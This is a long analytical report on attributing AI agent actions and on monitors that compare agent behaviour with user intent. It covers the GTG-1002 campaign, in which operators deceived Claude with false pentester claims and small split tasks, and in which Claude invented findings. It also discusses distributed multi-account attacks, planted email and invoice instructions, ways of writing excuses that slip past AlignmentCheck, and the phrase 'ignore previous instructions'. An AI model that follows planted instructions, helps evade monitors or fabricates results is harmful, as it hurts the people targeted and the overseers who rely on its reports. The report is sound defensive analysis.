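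To attribute an action, an investigator has to establish which agent performed it, whose permissions the agent used, who gave it the task and what it had read beforehand. CrowdStrike sells tools for parts of this. Falcon Guardian, which CrowdStrike (2026) introduced in September, links a user's prompt to the identity, the tool calls and the resulting actions on the computer. According to CrowdStrike's announcement, Continuous Identity for AI Agents gives each agent its own cryptographic identity and records its owner and caller when it delegates work to another agent. With separate identities, the employee's 50 files and the agent's 500 would at least appear under different names.

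This shows who did what, but not why. An intact chain from the prompt to the payment shows that the employee's agent paid the supplier twice. She may have asked for the second payment, the agent may have repeated a step after an error, or an invoice may have contained a planted instruction. The chain is still very useful, because the investigator can use it to find the right prompt and invoice to read.

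The difficulty of attribution also affects surveys that count incidents involving agents. In October 2026, Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* reported on a survey of 600 chief information security officers for the security company Trellix. They worked in the Americas, Asia-Pacific, Europe and the Middle East, at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Respondents at 95% of the companies "linked" at least one insider incident in the previous year to an AI agent or another autonomous system. Help Net Security notes that this figure includes even minor incidents. The wording also covers agents that caused an incident, agents that an attacker deceived and possibly agents that an employee merely used.

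Among the 587 companies that had an insider incident, respondents attributed an average of 43% of incidents to carelessness by employees and other trusted users, 29% to deliberate abuse by these users and 28% to AI or autonomous systems. The three shares add up to 100%, so they can't show when an incident had two causes, such as a careless employee giving an agent too much access and an attacker then redirecting it. Some respondents were probably guessing about the causes, since 63% said they couldn't see enough of how employees use AI tools. Trellix sells products for detecting and responding to such incidents and benefits if companies think of agents as a large new class of insider, though people still account for 72% of incidents in its figures.

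### One payroll file, two assignments

Suppose Marta, an office manager, has an agent that helps with administration. The agent opens the March payroll file and reads the rows for the 40 people in the Leeds office. It has permission to open the file, and no rule forbids reading those rows. It has read the same rows in previous months, so this does not depart from its baseline.

If Marta asked the agent to check that everyone in Leeds had received their March overtime, the access was proper, because the agent needed the file to do the job. If she asked it to book a restaurant for the same 40 people, it had no reason to read their salaries. The log entry is identical in both cases, including the number of rows. Help Net Security's article on the Abnormal AI survey says that a record that an agent opened a file "captures the action", while the assignment helps explain whether the agent had a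 reason to open it.

The assignment determines whether the access was proper, but if it was improper, the assignment doesn't show why the agent opened the file. The agent may have been looking for email addresses and picked a file that happened to contain them, or it may have been following an instruction planted on the restaurant's website to collect salaries. The agent's next actions would help distinguish these explanations. If it only needed addresses, it should go on to send invitations, but if it was following the planted instruction, it should try to send the salaries somewhere.

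The system also has to check what Marta herself is allowed to see. If she isn't allowed to see salaries and invented the overtime check to get them, the access was improper even though the agent did exactly what she asked. A system that compared the agent's actions only with its assignment would not flag it.

None of the triggers that Microsoft lists for its Risky Agents template refers to the task an agent was assigned. Meta's AlignmentCheck compares an agent's actions with the goal its user gave it. A record of the assignment should be fairly easy to keep for agents, because somebody usually typed it, whereas a manager who wants an employee to check the overtime may only ask in person.

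## Inferring a user's purpose from requests to an AI system: the GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The person who gives an agent a task can also lie about its purpose. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected a group that was using Claude to break into companies and government agencies while describing the work as defensive security testing. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The attackers had working Claude accounts, so Anthropic, much like an employer with a malicious insider, had to infer their purpose from their requests.

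### The false purpose and the divided work

The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. The attackers ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, inside their own framework, which assigned tasks, tracked progress and collected the results.

The operators deceived Claude by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and by using a framework that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and Claude carried it out without the context that would have shown its purpose.

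Anthropic estimates from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to an attack. In a shorter summary with the same title, Anthropic puts this at perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (The summary first said thousands per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day.)

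Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, but people did the rest, including the hardest part. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says that people had to build the framework. He thinks the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

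Anthropic says the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. The company then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. It doesn't say how long the group had been active, how many accounts it used, or how many innocent customers the same detection system had flagged.

### What outsiders could check

Security companies that report an attack usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses and file fingerprints the attackers used, so that others can check their own systems for them. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 included none. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report gave defenders nothing to act on and that existing tools already detect the off-the-shelf techniques it described. University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points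 out that defenders therefore can't tell whether they were among the victims. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had really accelerated and how often people had to intervene.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. This partly answers the complaint, because some defenders could search for the attackers, but the public still cannot verify Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90%.

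Others questioned the company's motives. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic does benefit if people believe that AI attacks require AI defences, which it sells, and Meta had released open models. Neither interest shows whether the report is accurate. A comparison with the security firm Volexity is more useful. In October 2025, Volexity claimed that a different group was using language models, and it published indicators along with the claim. It said that no single piece of evidence could prove this, and relied on the campaign's pace, its variety and some nonsensical decisions.

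Klein also combined several signals to attribute the campaign to the Chinese state. The infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of known groups, and the targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. The office hours are weak evidence because many people in the same time zone keep them, but the holiday points somewhat more specifically to China. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. The hackers may instead have thought that Claude was the best tool and that nobody would notice.

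### Why a tester and an intruder look alike

A penetration tester attacks an organisation's systems with its permission and reports the weaknesses. Suppose a tester and an intruder each ask Claude to check whether a bank's login page has a known flaw. If both type the same words, the request has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds exactly where they were. (An attacker who has hijacked an honest user's agent could make it send the same request too.)

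A user's statement "I'm a penetration tester" barely helps to distinguish testers from intruders. Suppose that 1 in 100 people who make a given request is an intruder and the rest are real penetration testers. If 80% of the testers mention their job, and 90% of the intruders claim to have it because they have learned that the claim works, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. The claim then moves the odds that the user is an intruder from 1:99 to 1:88, a slight increase, even though almost everyone who makes it is telling the truth.

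Later requests are better evidence of purpose because testing and espionage eventually require different actions. A tester needs to show that a weakness exists and write it up for the client. GTG-1002 had Claude sort stolen data by its value to an intelligence service, which few clients would hire a tester to do. But by the time a user asks for this, they have already taken the data.

The choice of targets can help a monitor infer the user's purpose sooner. A security tester could plausibly have one bank as a client, but it is less plausible that one tester would be working for banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries at the same time. A monitor can only notice this if it considers the account's requests together.

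### Sessions, accounts and linked accounts

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured how much better a monitor detects misuse when it reads a whole conversation. Their tests of divided tasks included 582 simulated conversations in which a user leads an agent towards a harmful goal in small steps, and 583 harmless counterparts. Each monitor was a language model that scored suspicion from 1 to 10. With the false-positive rate capped at 10%, a monitor that read only the agent's current message had a recall of 78%. A monitor that read the conversation so far and judged the intent of the tasks together had a recall of 96%.

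However, most of the monitor's alarms came early. Even at the threshold that gave the best timing, only 17% of the harmful conversations had their first alarm between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. When the researchers instead asked the monitor to judge what the agent was doing, from the same conversation, this rose to 43% and recall was still 94%. An early warning is welcome if the user is an attacker, but an alarm about a preparatory step may be based on something that honest people also do.

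Rereading the whole conversation after every new message also requires more processing. In one of the simulated conversations, which has 72 messages, a monitor that reads each message once reads 72, while one that rereads from the beginning each time reads 1 + 2 + … + 72 = 2,628. If the messages were equally long, that would be 36.5 times as much text, although Pramod and colleagues say the gap is usually smaller in practice.

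An attacker can also spread the steps over several accounts, so that no single conversation contains enough evidence. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack and a monitor built to catch it. In the attack, one language model receives the goal, a difficult hacking exercise, and gives other agents narrow jobs that it describes as ordinary engineering. A standard monitor that read each agent's transcript separately caught only about 20% of these attacks, though it caught nearly all those that divided the task within a single conversation.

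The new monitor first scores each request for suspicion, as a standard one does. It then converts the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and uses that list to group the request with similar ones from any account. If a request is fairly suspicious, or its group contains several moderately suspicious ones, a second language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

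The researchers hid the attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | What the monitor considers | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Each conversation separately | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Similar conversations across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
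| 100 | Each conversation separately | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Similar conversations across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

At a more sensitive setting, with 100 times as much harmless traffic, the linked monitor caught 85% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 4.30%, compared with 9.01% for the standard monitor at the same detection rate. The extra delay was negligible for about 99% of requests because the second model rarely had to process anything.

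Linking accounts helps, but a false-positive rate of 1.47% still means 14,700 wrongful refusals per million harmless conversations. Real attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in 100, and Brown and colleagues report that their monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows.

The experiment also did not test the hardest distinction, between an intruder and a security tester. Its harmless traffic came from records of coding agents and web chats, and its policy treated every hacking exercise as forbidden. The monitor therefore had only the easier task of distinguishing hacking from other work. Several colleagues testing one client's systems could look very much like a distributed attack, and the false-positive rates above are little guide to how often the monitor would wrongly flag them.

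Giving a monitor the full history can make it catch fewer attacks. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) tested language models on 26 attacks spread over several sessions. A model that judged each session separately caught 14, one that read the full log caught 13, and one that read a selection from the log caught 19. In six cases, the full log hid an attack that was visible in a single session, because the harmless material diluted the signal.

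It is unclear how much of this Anthropic did in 2025. Brown and colleagues write that the company identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions, but Anthropic's report doesn't say that. A "sustained" attack could have stood out because of the volume of requests from one account. The report does say Anthropic was developing new techniques for investigating large distributed operations.

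### Verifying who the user is

AI companies can avoid some of this guesswork by asking security professionals to prove who they are. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, relaxes the blocks on security work for approved users at three levels.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming weaknesses | Authorised penetration testing, writing attack tools | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
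| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. A company's own red team must also provide evidence of competence, such as professional certificates, and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A successful application covers only work on the organisation's own systems, so a firm that tests its clients' systems has to apply separately. Some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain forbidden at every level.

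OpenAI runs a similar programme, which its *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes as "identity and trust-based". In April 2026 OpenAI planned to expand it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer requests from vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who may use the most sensitive capabilities. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual members must pass a government ID check. Since 1 September 2026 they have also had to log in with a passkey tied to a physical device, or return to standard access.

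Such checks would have made GTG-1002's lie much harder to support. Anyone can type a job title into a prompt, but few intruders have a recognised testing accreditation, so the accreditation is real evidence of an honest purpose. A state could still set up a front company or steal a tester's login, and the second risk helps explain why both programmes require stronger account security. A genuine tester might also attack a system that the client never agreed to include. Anthropic asks red teams to confirm that they have permission for each test, but its published requirements don't include proof of permission for every target. A verified tester who turns to crime is an insider with unusually powerful tools, and the AI company would again have to infer their purpose from their requests.

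### Refused defenders and missed attackers

How suspicious a company should be depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a user is an intruder, *H* the harm done by helping an intruder and *C* the harm done by refusing an honest user. Refusing does less harm on average when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*)

If helping an intruder is 100 times as harmful as refusing a defender, the company should refuse once *p*, the probability that the user is an intruder, exceeds about 1%. This policy can be reasonable even though, at that threshold, 99 out of every 100 people it refuses are honest.

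Both *H* and *C* are hard to estimate. *H* is only the damage that the AI system adds, so if Beaumont is right that the attackers used little beyond existing tools, *H* is smaller than the damage from the whole intrusion. Klein's estimate that Claude replaced a team of about ten suggests that *H* is still considerable. *C* includes the weaknesses that a refused defender would have fixed. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that the company first gave its most capable models to a small group of organisations so that they could repair critical software before attackers had anything comparable. Defenders who are wrongly refused lose some of that head start.

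The best argument for verification is that it reduces *C*, because an honest user who can prove their identity is delayed rather than permanently refused. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved three hours later, and calls the block correct. But that is one person's experience, and a penetration tester who waits more than two weeks for Red Team Access may miss the client's deadline. Anthropic also warns approved users that its safeguards may still block some permitted work, but doesn't say how often.

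The delay is longer for some people than for others. An independent researcher can get only Defense Access, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old and evidence of recent work. A well-funded espionage group may be able to assemble such documents more easily than an honest volunteer can.

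### The privacy cost of linking conversations

Verification also makes monitoring easier. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) propose tracking each user's requests over time. This requires a stable account, and they note that attackers may switch accounts to escape. Switching is harder if every new account needs a new passport, but the company then has a record of each user's requests, linked to a government ID.

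Everyone who joins Anthropic's verification programme must accept data retention, so that Anthropic can look for misuse, and by default must also accept human review of automated flags. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, doesn't yet support such reviews, so only organisations with an exemption from data retention can use the programme there. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage that they control. Control over storage matters a great deal to security teams, because their conversations may describe unfixed weaknesses that an attacker could exploit if the data were stolen. Anthropic's guide to the programme doesn't give a retention period.

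Linking accounts affects people who never applied for anything. The monitor that Brown and colleagues built compares each request with material from other users, and its second model may read excerpts from several accounts at once. An innocent person's conversation can therefore become evidence about a stranger who does similar work. Keeping more of this material doesn't necessarily make the monitor more accurate. Six people who spent two months trying to defeat the system found that ambiguous examples kept in its memory too long caused many false alarms.

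Aggregated analysis is less intrusive than ordinary monitoring. Brown and colleagues contrast their monitor with Clio, a method published in 2024 that periodically groups past conversations to show how people use AI. They consider Clio too slow and expensive for stopping attacks as they happen. A company could use it to notice that a certain kind of request is becoming common without reading any named person's conversations. But the company has to trace the group back to an account to ban somebody, and that person's privacy is then no better protected than under ordinary monitoring.

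Some people may lose privacy even when the AI system refuses to help them. Pramod and colleagues tested conversations in which the agent refused the first harmful request. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48% of these conversations. The researchers call monitoring a form of surveillance and warn that such flags could send conversations to human reviewers even when no harm was imminent. Claude could refuse to help an honest tester, and a stranger could then read about the client's unpatched systems.

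## Comparing an agent's actions with its user's goal: Meta's AlignmentCheck

The operators behind GTG-1002 lied to Claude about what they wanted. Monitoring is easier when the user is honest, because the monitor can compare each of the agent's actions with the user's request. Meta's AlignmentCheck does this, mainly to catch goal hijacking through prompt injection. It doesn't protect against a malicious user, because an agent that helps one is doing what its user asked.

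Meta released AlignmentCheck in April 2025 as part of LlamaFirewall, a free collection of security tools for AI agents. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes AlignmentCheck as experimental, although Meta was already running the collection in its production systems. LlamaFirewall also includes PromptGuard 2, a small classifier that scans text for typical attack phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and a tool that looks for insecure code.

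### What AlignmentCheck reads and decides

Each time the agent chooses an action, AlignmentCheck gives a second language model the user's original request, a record of the agent's earlier steps, and that action with the agent's written reasoning for it. It leaves out what the agent's tools returned, such as the text of emails and web pages, because an instruction planted there could mislead the second model too.

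The second model judges whether the action serves a goal the user did not intend. Meta instructs the model to assume that an action is aligned when in doubt. An action that is only loosely related to the request counts as aligned, and so does an unrelated action with no effect, such as waiting. An unrelated action that has an effect counts as misaligned. In one of Meta's examples, a user wants a summary of the latest news about renewable energy. Searching for news is aligned, but opening the user's private notes "to gather more context" is not. In another, the agent checks David's availability before scheduling a meeting with him. The check is aligned even though nobody asked for it.

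The model writes its observation and reasoning, then a verdict of true or false. If the model finds that the goal has shifted, LlamaFirewall stops the agent before it can do harm.

AlignmentCheck performs a limited form of intent inference, because the model considers only one possible goal, the user's request, and doesn't have to identify what else the agent might be pursuing. It can therefore flag both an agent that an attacker has hijacked and one that has strayed from the task on its own, but its verdict doesn't distinguish them. An administrator still has to find out whether to search the inbox for a planted instruction or just restart the task.

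### From summarising emails to forwarding them

Suppose Omar asks his agent to summarise the morning's twelve emails. One of them, apparently from a supplier, contains a request for whoever processes the mailbox to forward all invoices to an outside address. The request is politely worded and has none of the usual attack phrases, so PromptGuard lets it through.

| Step | Action the agent chooses | Reason the agent writes | Likely verdict |
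|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the morning's emails | It needs to find them | Aligned |
| 2 | Open all twelve | It needs their contents for the summary | Aligned |
| 3 | Forward three invoices to the outside address | One of the emails asks for this | Misaligned, so LlamaFirewall stops the agent |

The monitor never receives the supplier's email, but it can still reach the right verdict at step 3, because forwarding invoices does not help to write a summary and the agent has written where the idea came from. Chennabasappa and colleagues note that agents often do this, for example by writing that they are transferring money because a website told them to.

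The verdict is less certain if the agent writes a better excuse, for example that it is saving copies of the invoices so that the summary will be complete. Forwarding them would then look loosely related to the request, and the monitor could allow it because it is instructed to assume alignment when in doubt. The outside address should still make the monitor suspicious, because people rarely send backups to strangers.

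An attack that stays within the request is even harder to catch. For example, the planted sentence could be an instruction to include a phishing link in the summary. Omar asked for a summary, and a monitor that hasn't read the emails can't detect that the link doesn't belong in it. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which describes another defence for agents, excludes such attacks because they involve no tool call that the defence could block.

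### Meta's own tests

Meta first tested AlignmentCheck on 600 simulated tasks in a smartphone-like environment, half of them with a planted instruction. With Llama 4 Maverick as the monitor, recall was 83% and the false-positive rate was 2.5%. Smaller models had more false positives. In one printed example, an agent meant to fill a shopping cart started listing flats to rent. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, flagged it, but its stated reason was that the agent was searching for products badly, an error that a score based only on verdicts would miss.

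The second test used AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks and matching prompt-injection attacks. Chennabasappa and colleagues replayed stored records of ten language models doing the tasks, with and without attacks, through the monitor instead of running agents themselves. They counted a successful attack as prevented if the monitor flagged it at any point, and a completed task as failed if the monitor flagged the harmless run.

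| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% |

AlignmentCheck prevented about 84% of the attacks that would have succeeded. But it also stopped about one in ten of the tasks that the agents would have completed (4.6 of 47.7 percentage points), roughly four times the false-positive rate in Meta's first test. The number of checks may explain the difference. The printed example from the first test has one verdict per monitor, whereas AlignmentCheck examines every step in AgentDojo, and a single false alarm fails the whole task. If each check has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, four independent checks have a 9.6% chance of at least one.

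Both tests also contain far more attacks than an ordinary company would see. If attackers hijack 10 of a company's 10,000 tasks, the rates from the first test produce about 8 correct alarms and 250 false ones, a precision of about 3%. If the false-positive rate is closer to 10%, there are about 1,000 false alarms. LlamaFirewall stops the agent when it raises an alarm, so somebody has to restart the task or finish it by hand after each false alarm.

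These figures are estimates because they come from replaying stored runs. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) uses a similar method and explains that replay can overstate protection, because a live agent might find a way around a blocked action. Replay could also overstate the loss of completed tasks, because a live agent might finish its task in another permitted way. The first problem matters less for AlignmentCheck if it halts the agent completely. A more serious limit is that the recorded attackers weren't trying to deceive AlignmentCheck. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) treats its own detection rates as upper bounds because an attacker who targets a particular detector would lower them.

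### How the results hold up in 2026

Newer agents are much harder to hijack with AgentDojo's standard attack. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls* reports that the attack succeeded 45.7% of the time against an undefended GPT-4o. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), it never succeeded against either of two undefended 2026 models, though each was tested on only 20 pairs of tasks and attacks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), it succeeded less than 10% of the time against an undefended DeepSeek-v4-Pro.

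AlignmentCheck would therefore prevent far fewer attacks from succeeding on AgentDojo today, but could still interrupt harmless tasks. A filter can easily do more harm than good. PIGuard, a different filter, reduced the standard attack's success against DeepSeek-v4-Pro to zero, but also reduced the share of tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. The better argument for keeping a monitor is that attackers will write new instructions, though these can also get past a filter. Even with PIGuard, AutoDojo's automatically generated attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-v4-Pro 8.2% of the time overall and 13.2% on banking tasks.

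Two larger evaluations from 2026 examine other monitors that compare actions with requests. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,264 actions by agents that operate a computer through its screen. Human reviewers labelled 1,000 of them as misaligned. An action counts as aligned if it serves the user's instruction, has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and can reasonably be seen as contributing to the task. Inefficient or failed actions can still count as aligned if they are genuine attempts.

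Ning and colleagues compared two earlier monitors with their own, DeAction. Task Shield breaks the request and the agent's actions into small instructions and compares them in pairs. InferAct infers which task the agent appears to be doing and compares that with the request, so it is the purest example of intent inference of the three. DeAction first allows actions that are obviously part of the task. For any other action, it looks for planted instructions on the screen, works out what the action does, predicts its consequences and compares the action with the request. The results below use GPT-5.1 Thinking as the underlying model, and the false-positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

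| Monitor | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferAct | 70.1% | 56.0% | about 44% |
| Task Shield | 73.6% | 61.3% | about 37% |
| DeAction | 76.8% | 89.9% | about 7% |

Since 44% of the actions were misaligned, a program that flagged every action would have had a precision of 44%, and the two earlier monitors did only moderately better. DeAction is clearly more accurate, but its 7% false-alarm rate applies to each action. If errors were independent, a harmless ten-step task would have about a 50% chance of at least one false alarm. DeAction makes these errors less disruptive by explaining its objection to the agent, which can then propose another action. In live tests, it cut the attack success rate by over 90%, and agents completed at least as many harmless tasks as before.

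*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) studies misunderstandings that involve no attacker. For instance, a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel, and the agent sends Daniel the money. Across 11 language models, a monitor that only judged whether an action was aligned made errors on 44.3% of the misaligned cases in one benchmark and intervened in 31.2% of the successful tasks in another.

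Their own monitor, ProvenanceGuard, requires evidence for each part of an action. It checks whether the tool fits the request, whether the details (an amount or a recipient, for example) come from the request or earlier results, and whether the request could reasonably mean something else. The first check has a formal definition. For a tool *t*, a request *q* and a set of tool descriptions *D*,

ToolProven(*t*, *q*, *D*) = there is a description *d* in *D* and a subtask *s* such that *d* describes *t*, *s* contributes to *q*, and *d* is relevant to *s*

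In Omar's case, the forwarding tool has a description, but no subtask of writing a summary requires it, so the check fails. ProvenanceGuard reduced the error rate on misaligned cases from 44.3% to 2.1% on the first benchmark and from 32.4% to 18.7% on the second. It still intervened in 13.0% of successful tasks.

These results partly weaken the case for AlignmentCheck, since they suggest that a language model asked a general question about alignment is often wrong. However, AlignmentCheck, unlike the simple monitor, has worked examples and explicit rules for doubtful cases. Sending money to Daniel instead of requesting it is also a subtler error than abandoning a shopping cart to list flats.

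### How much a monitor should read: Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Planted instructions can reach AlignmentCheck even though it doesn't read emails or web pages, because it reads the agent's reasoning and the agent may repeat them there. Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could write instructions aimed at both the agent and the monitor. They recommend first scanning the monitor's input with PromptGuard, but PromptGuard mainly catches familiar phrases.

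Google further restricts what its monitor can see. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, December 2025) describes the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that checks the actions of Chrome's browsing agent. The critic sees only metadata describing the proposed action, and no unfiltered web content. If the action doesn't serve the user's goal, the critic vetoes it and sends feedback to the agent, which can make a new plan or, after repeated failures, return control to the user.

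Parker says this design prevents web pages from poisoning the critic directly. An attacker may still be able to influence the description the critic receives, because the agent reads the page before proposing its action. Parker concedes that the critic has less context, but argues that its job is simpler because it only approves or rejects actions. His post gives no recall or false-positive rate.

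The missing context matters when the right action depends on something the agent has read. Suppose Omar asks his agent to pay the plumber's invoice, but an attacker has added a false notice that the plumber's bank details have changed. Without access to the invoice, a monitor can't distinguish a payment to the plumber from one to the attacker, because both appear to match Omar's request. With access, it might flag the notice or accept it as genuine, as many people would.

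ProvenanceGuard has this second difficulty because it accepts earlier tool results as evidence, so the thief's account number could count as a properly sourced detail. Its evaluation was not designed to test malicious instructions, and the figures don't measure this risk.

Experiments offer some support for both designs. In *NetInjectBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer networks, an unprotected agent chose unsafe actions in 82.5% of attack scenarios. Adding a second model that reviewed the choice without seeing the untrusted text reduced this to 10%, but that model still needed a separate, trusted record of authorised changes. DeAction reads the whole screen, including the planted text, and still stopped most attacks, though these came from an existing benchmark and were not written to fool DeAction.

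Besides the critic, Chrome uses a separate classifier that checks the pages for planted instructions. Google also designed the browser to limit the agent to websites relevant to the task, although the first version of this limit was simpler than the full design. The agent should also ask the user before it completes a purchase, makes a payment or sends a message. This confirmation step is probably the most useful safeguard in the plumber's case, provided that Omar checks the account number.

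### Single actions and their combined purpose

*Beyond Authorization*, a blog post by Zenity, which sells security software for agents, distinguishes "input intent", what the user is asking for, from "execution intent", the objective that the agent's actions serve together. Each action may fit the request while the actions as a whole serve a different objective.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) gives the example of an agent that queries the customer database and then emails a partner, both of which it is permitted to do. If the user asked for an update on the partner's orders, both steps seem reasonable, but they leak data if the agent puts the whole customer list in the email. The agent may also have summarised or reworded the data between the two steps, which makes the data difficult to trace.

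Meta instructs AlignmentCheck to judge only an agent's latest action and to use the earlier steps as context, although Chennabasappa and colleagues write that it reasons over the entire record of the agent's work. It could detect the leak at the second step if the email's contents appear in the action, but it would be much less likely to detect a leak if the agent sent one customer's details in each of a hundred ordinary updates.

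Judging only the combined result has the opposite weakness. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a cooking assistant that turns on the microphone while looking for recipes. What it picks up about ingredients may help it suggest a good dinner, so its work as a whole serves the request. But a request for recipes doesn't authorise it to record the kitchen.

A detector that reviews a whole task can also miss a few bad steps among many good ones. *DriftNet* (2026) presents a detector that classifies an agent's whole trajectory, the ordered record of everything in the task. It made only 26 errors on 1,722 test trajectories, and 12 of those were missed attacks. In 11 of the 12, the attacker had corrupted one or two steps of an otherwise normal run. A company that can tolerate the delay would benefit from using both kinds of check.

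### Vague requests, changed plans and unwritten policies

A monitor can compare an action with a request only as precisely as the user has worded the request. One research team gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "handle" some payment requests. The agent pays them, although the user may have wanted to reject them or just see a list. If the monitor allows any plausible reading, it misses bad payments. If it flags the action whenever another reading is possible, it interrupts users who were happy to leave the choice to the agent. *Agent-Sentry* leaves out such cases, including "pay the bill" when there are several bills.

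Users who make less specific requests are also easier to attack. On AutoDojo's banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the action itself open, compared with 13.9% when the request was fully specified. Some of the groups were small, but the pattern is plausible. If Omar tells the agent to do whatever the supplier's email asks, the agent has to take instructions from an email, and a planted instruction looks much like the others.

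A monitor that holds only the original request can also raise a false alarm when the user changes their mind. The agent that started listing flats had read a planted message beginning "I want to start over", and took it for a new request from the user. If the user really had sent that message, listing flats would have been correct. The developer can update the monitor's copy of the request whenever the user writes again, but the system must know which messages are really from the user. That was harder to tell in Meta's test because the user's real request, like the planted message, had reached the agent through a tool.

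Sometimes an agent has to change its plan because of what it finds. In one AgentDojo run, a user wanted feedback on two colleagues' websites. AlignmentCheck let the agent open the first, then flagged it for trying to open a third site the user hadn't mentioned. This run contained an attack, so the alarm was justified. But if the first page had said the colleague's site had moved to that address, opening it would have been sensible, and a monitor that can't read the page could not have detected this.

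Company policy can cause both false alarms and missed violations. Suppose Omar's employer requires a copy of every client email to go to the compliance department. If the agent follows this rule but Omar's request doesn't mention it, the monitor may flag the agent for emailing someone Omar never named. If Omar asks the agent to send client files to a contractor and company policy forbids it, the action matches his request and raises no alarm. Comparing actions with the goal also doesn't reliably catch an agent that breaks a limit to finish its assigned task.

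Written policies can fill part of this gap. *NOMOS* (2026) turns them into fixed checks on an agent's tool calls. On AgentDojo tasks, this reduced the attack success rate from 46.5% to zero, while the completion rate for harmless tasks fell by 8.3 percentage points. Like other rules, though, these checks can block legitimate actions that are new. In *aiAuthZ*, a strict list of permitted payments blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, and task completion fell from 100% to 80%. Neither kind of monitor can use a policy that colleagues understand but haven't written down.

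### What Zenity and Proofpoint claim to detect

Security companies now sell products that make similar comparisons. According to Help Net Security's *Proofpoint addresses AI threats with intent-based security* (2026), Proofpoint AI Security continuously checks whether an AI system's behaviour fits the original request, company policies and the system's intended purpose. These three standards can conflict, as they do when Omar asks for something that policy forbids. The announcement cites research by Acuvity, which Proofpoint had recently bought, that found 70% of organisations lack optimised AI governance. The research concerns the demand for such products rather than their accuracy.

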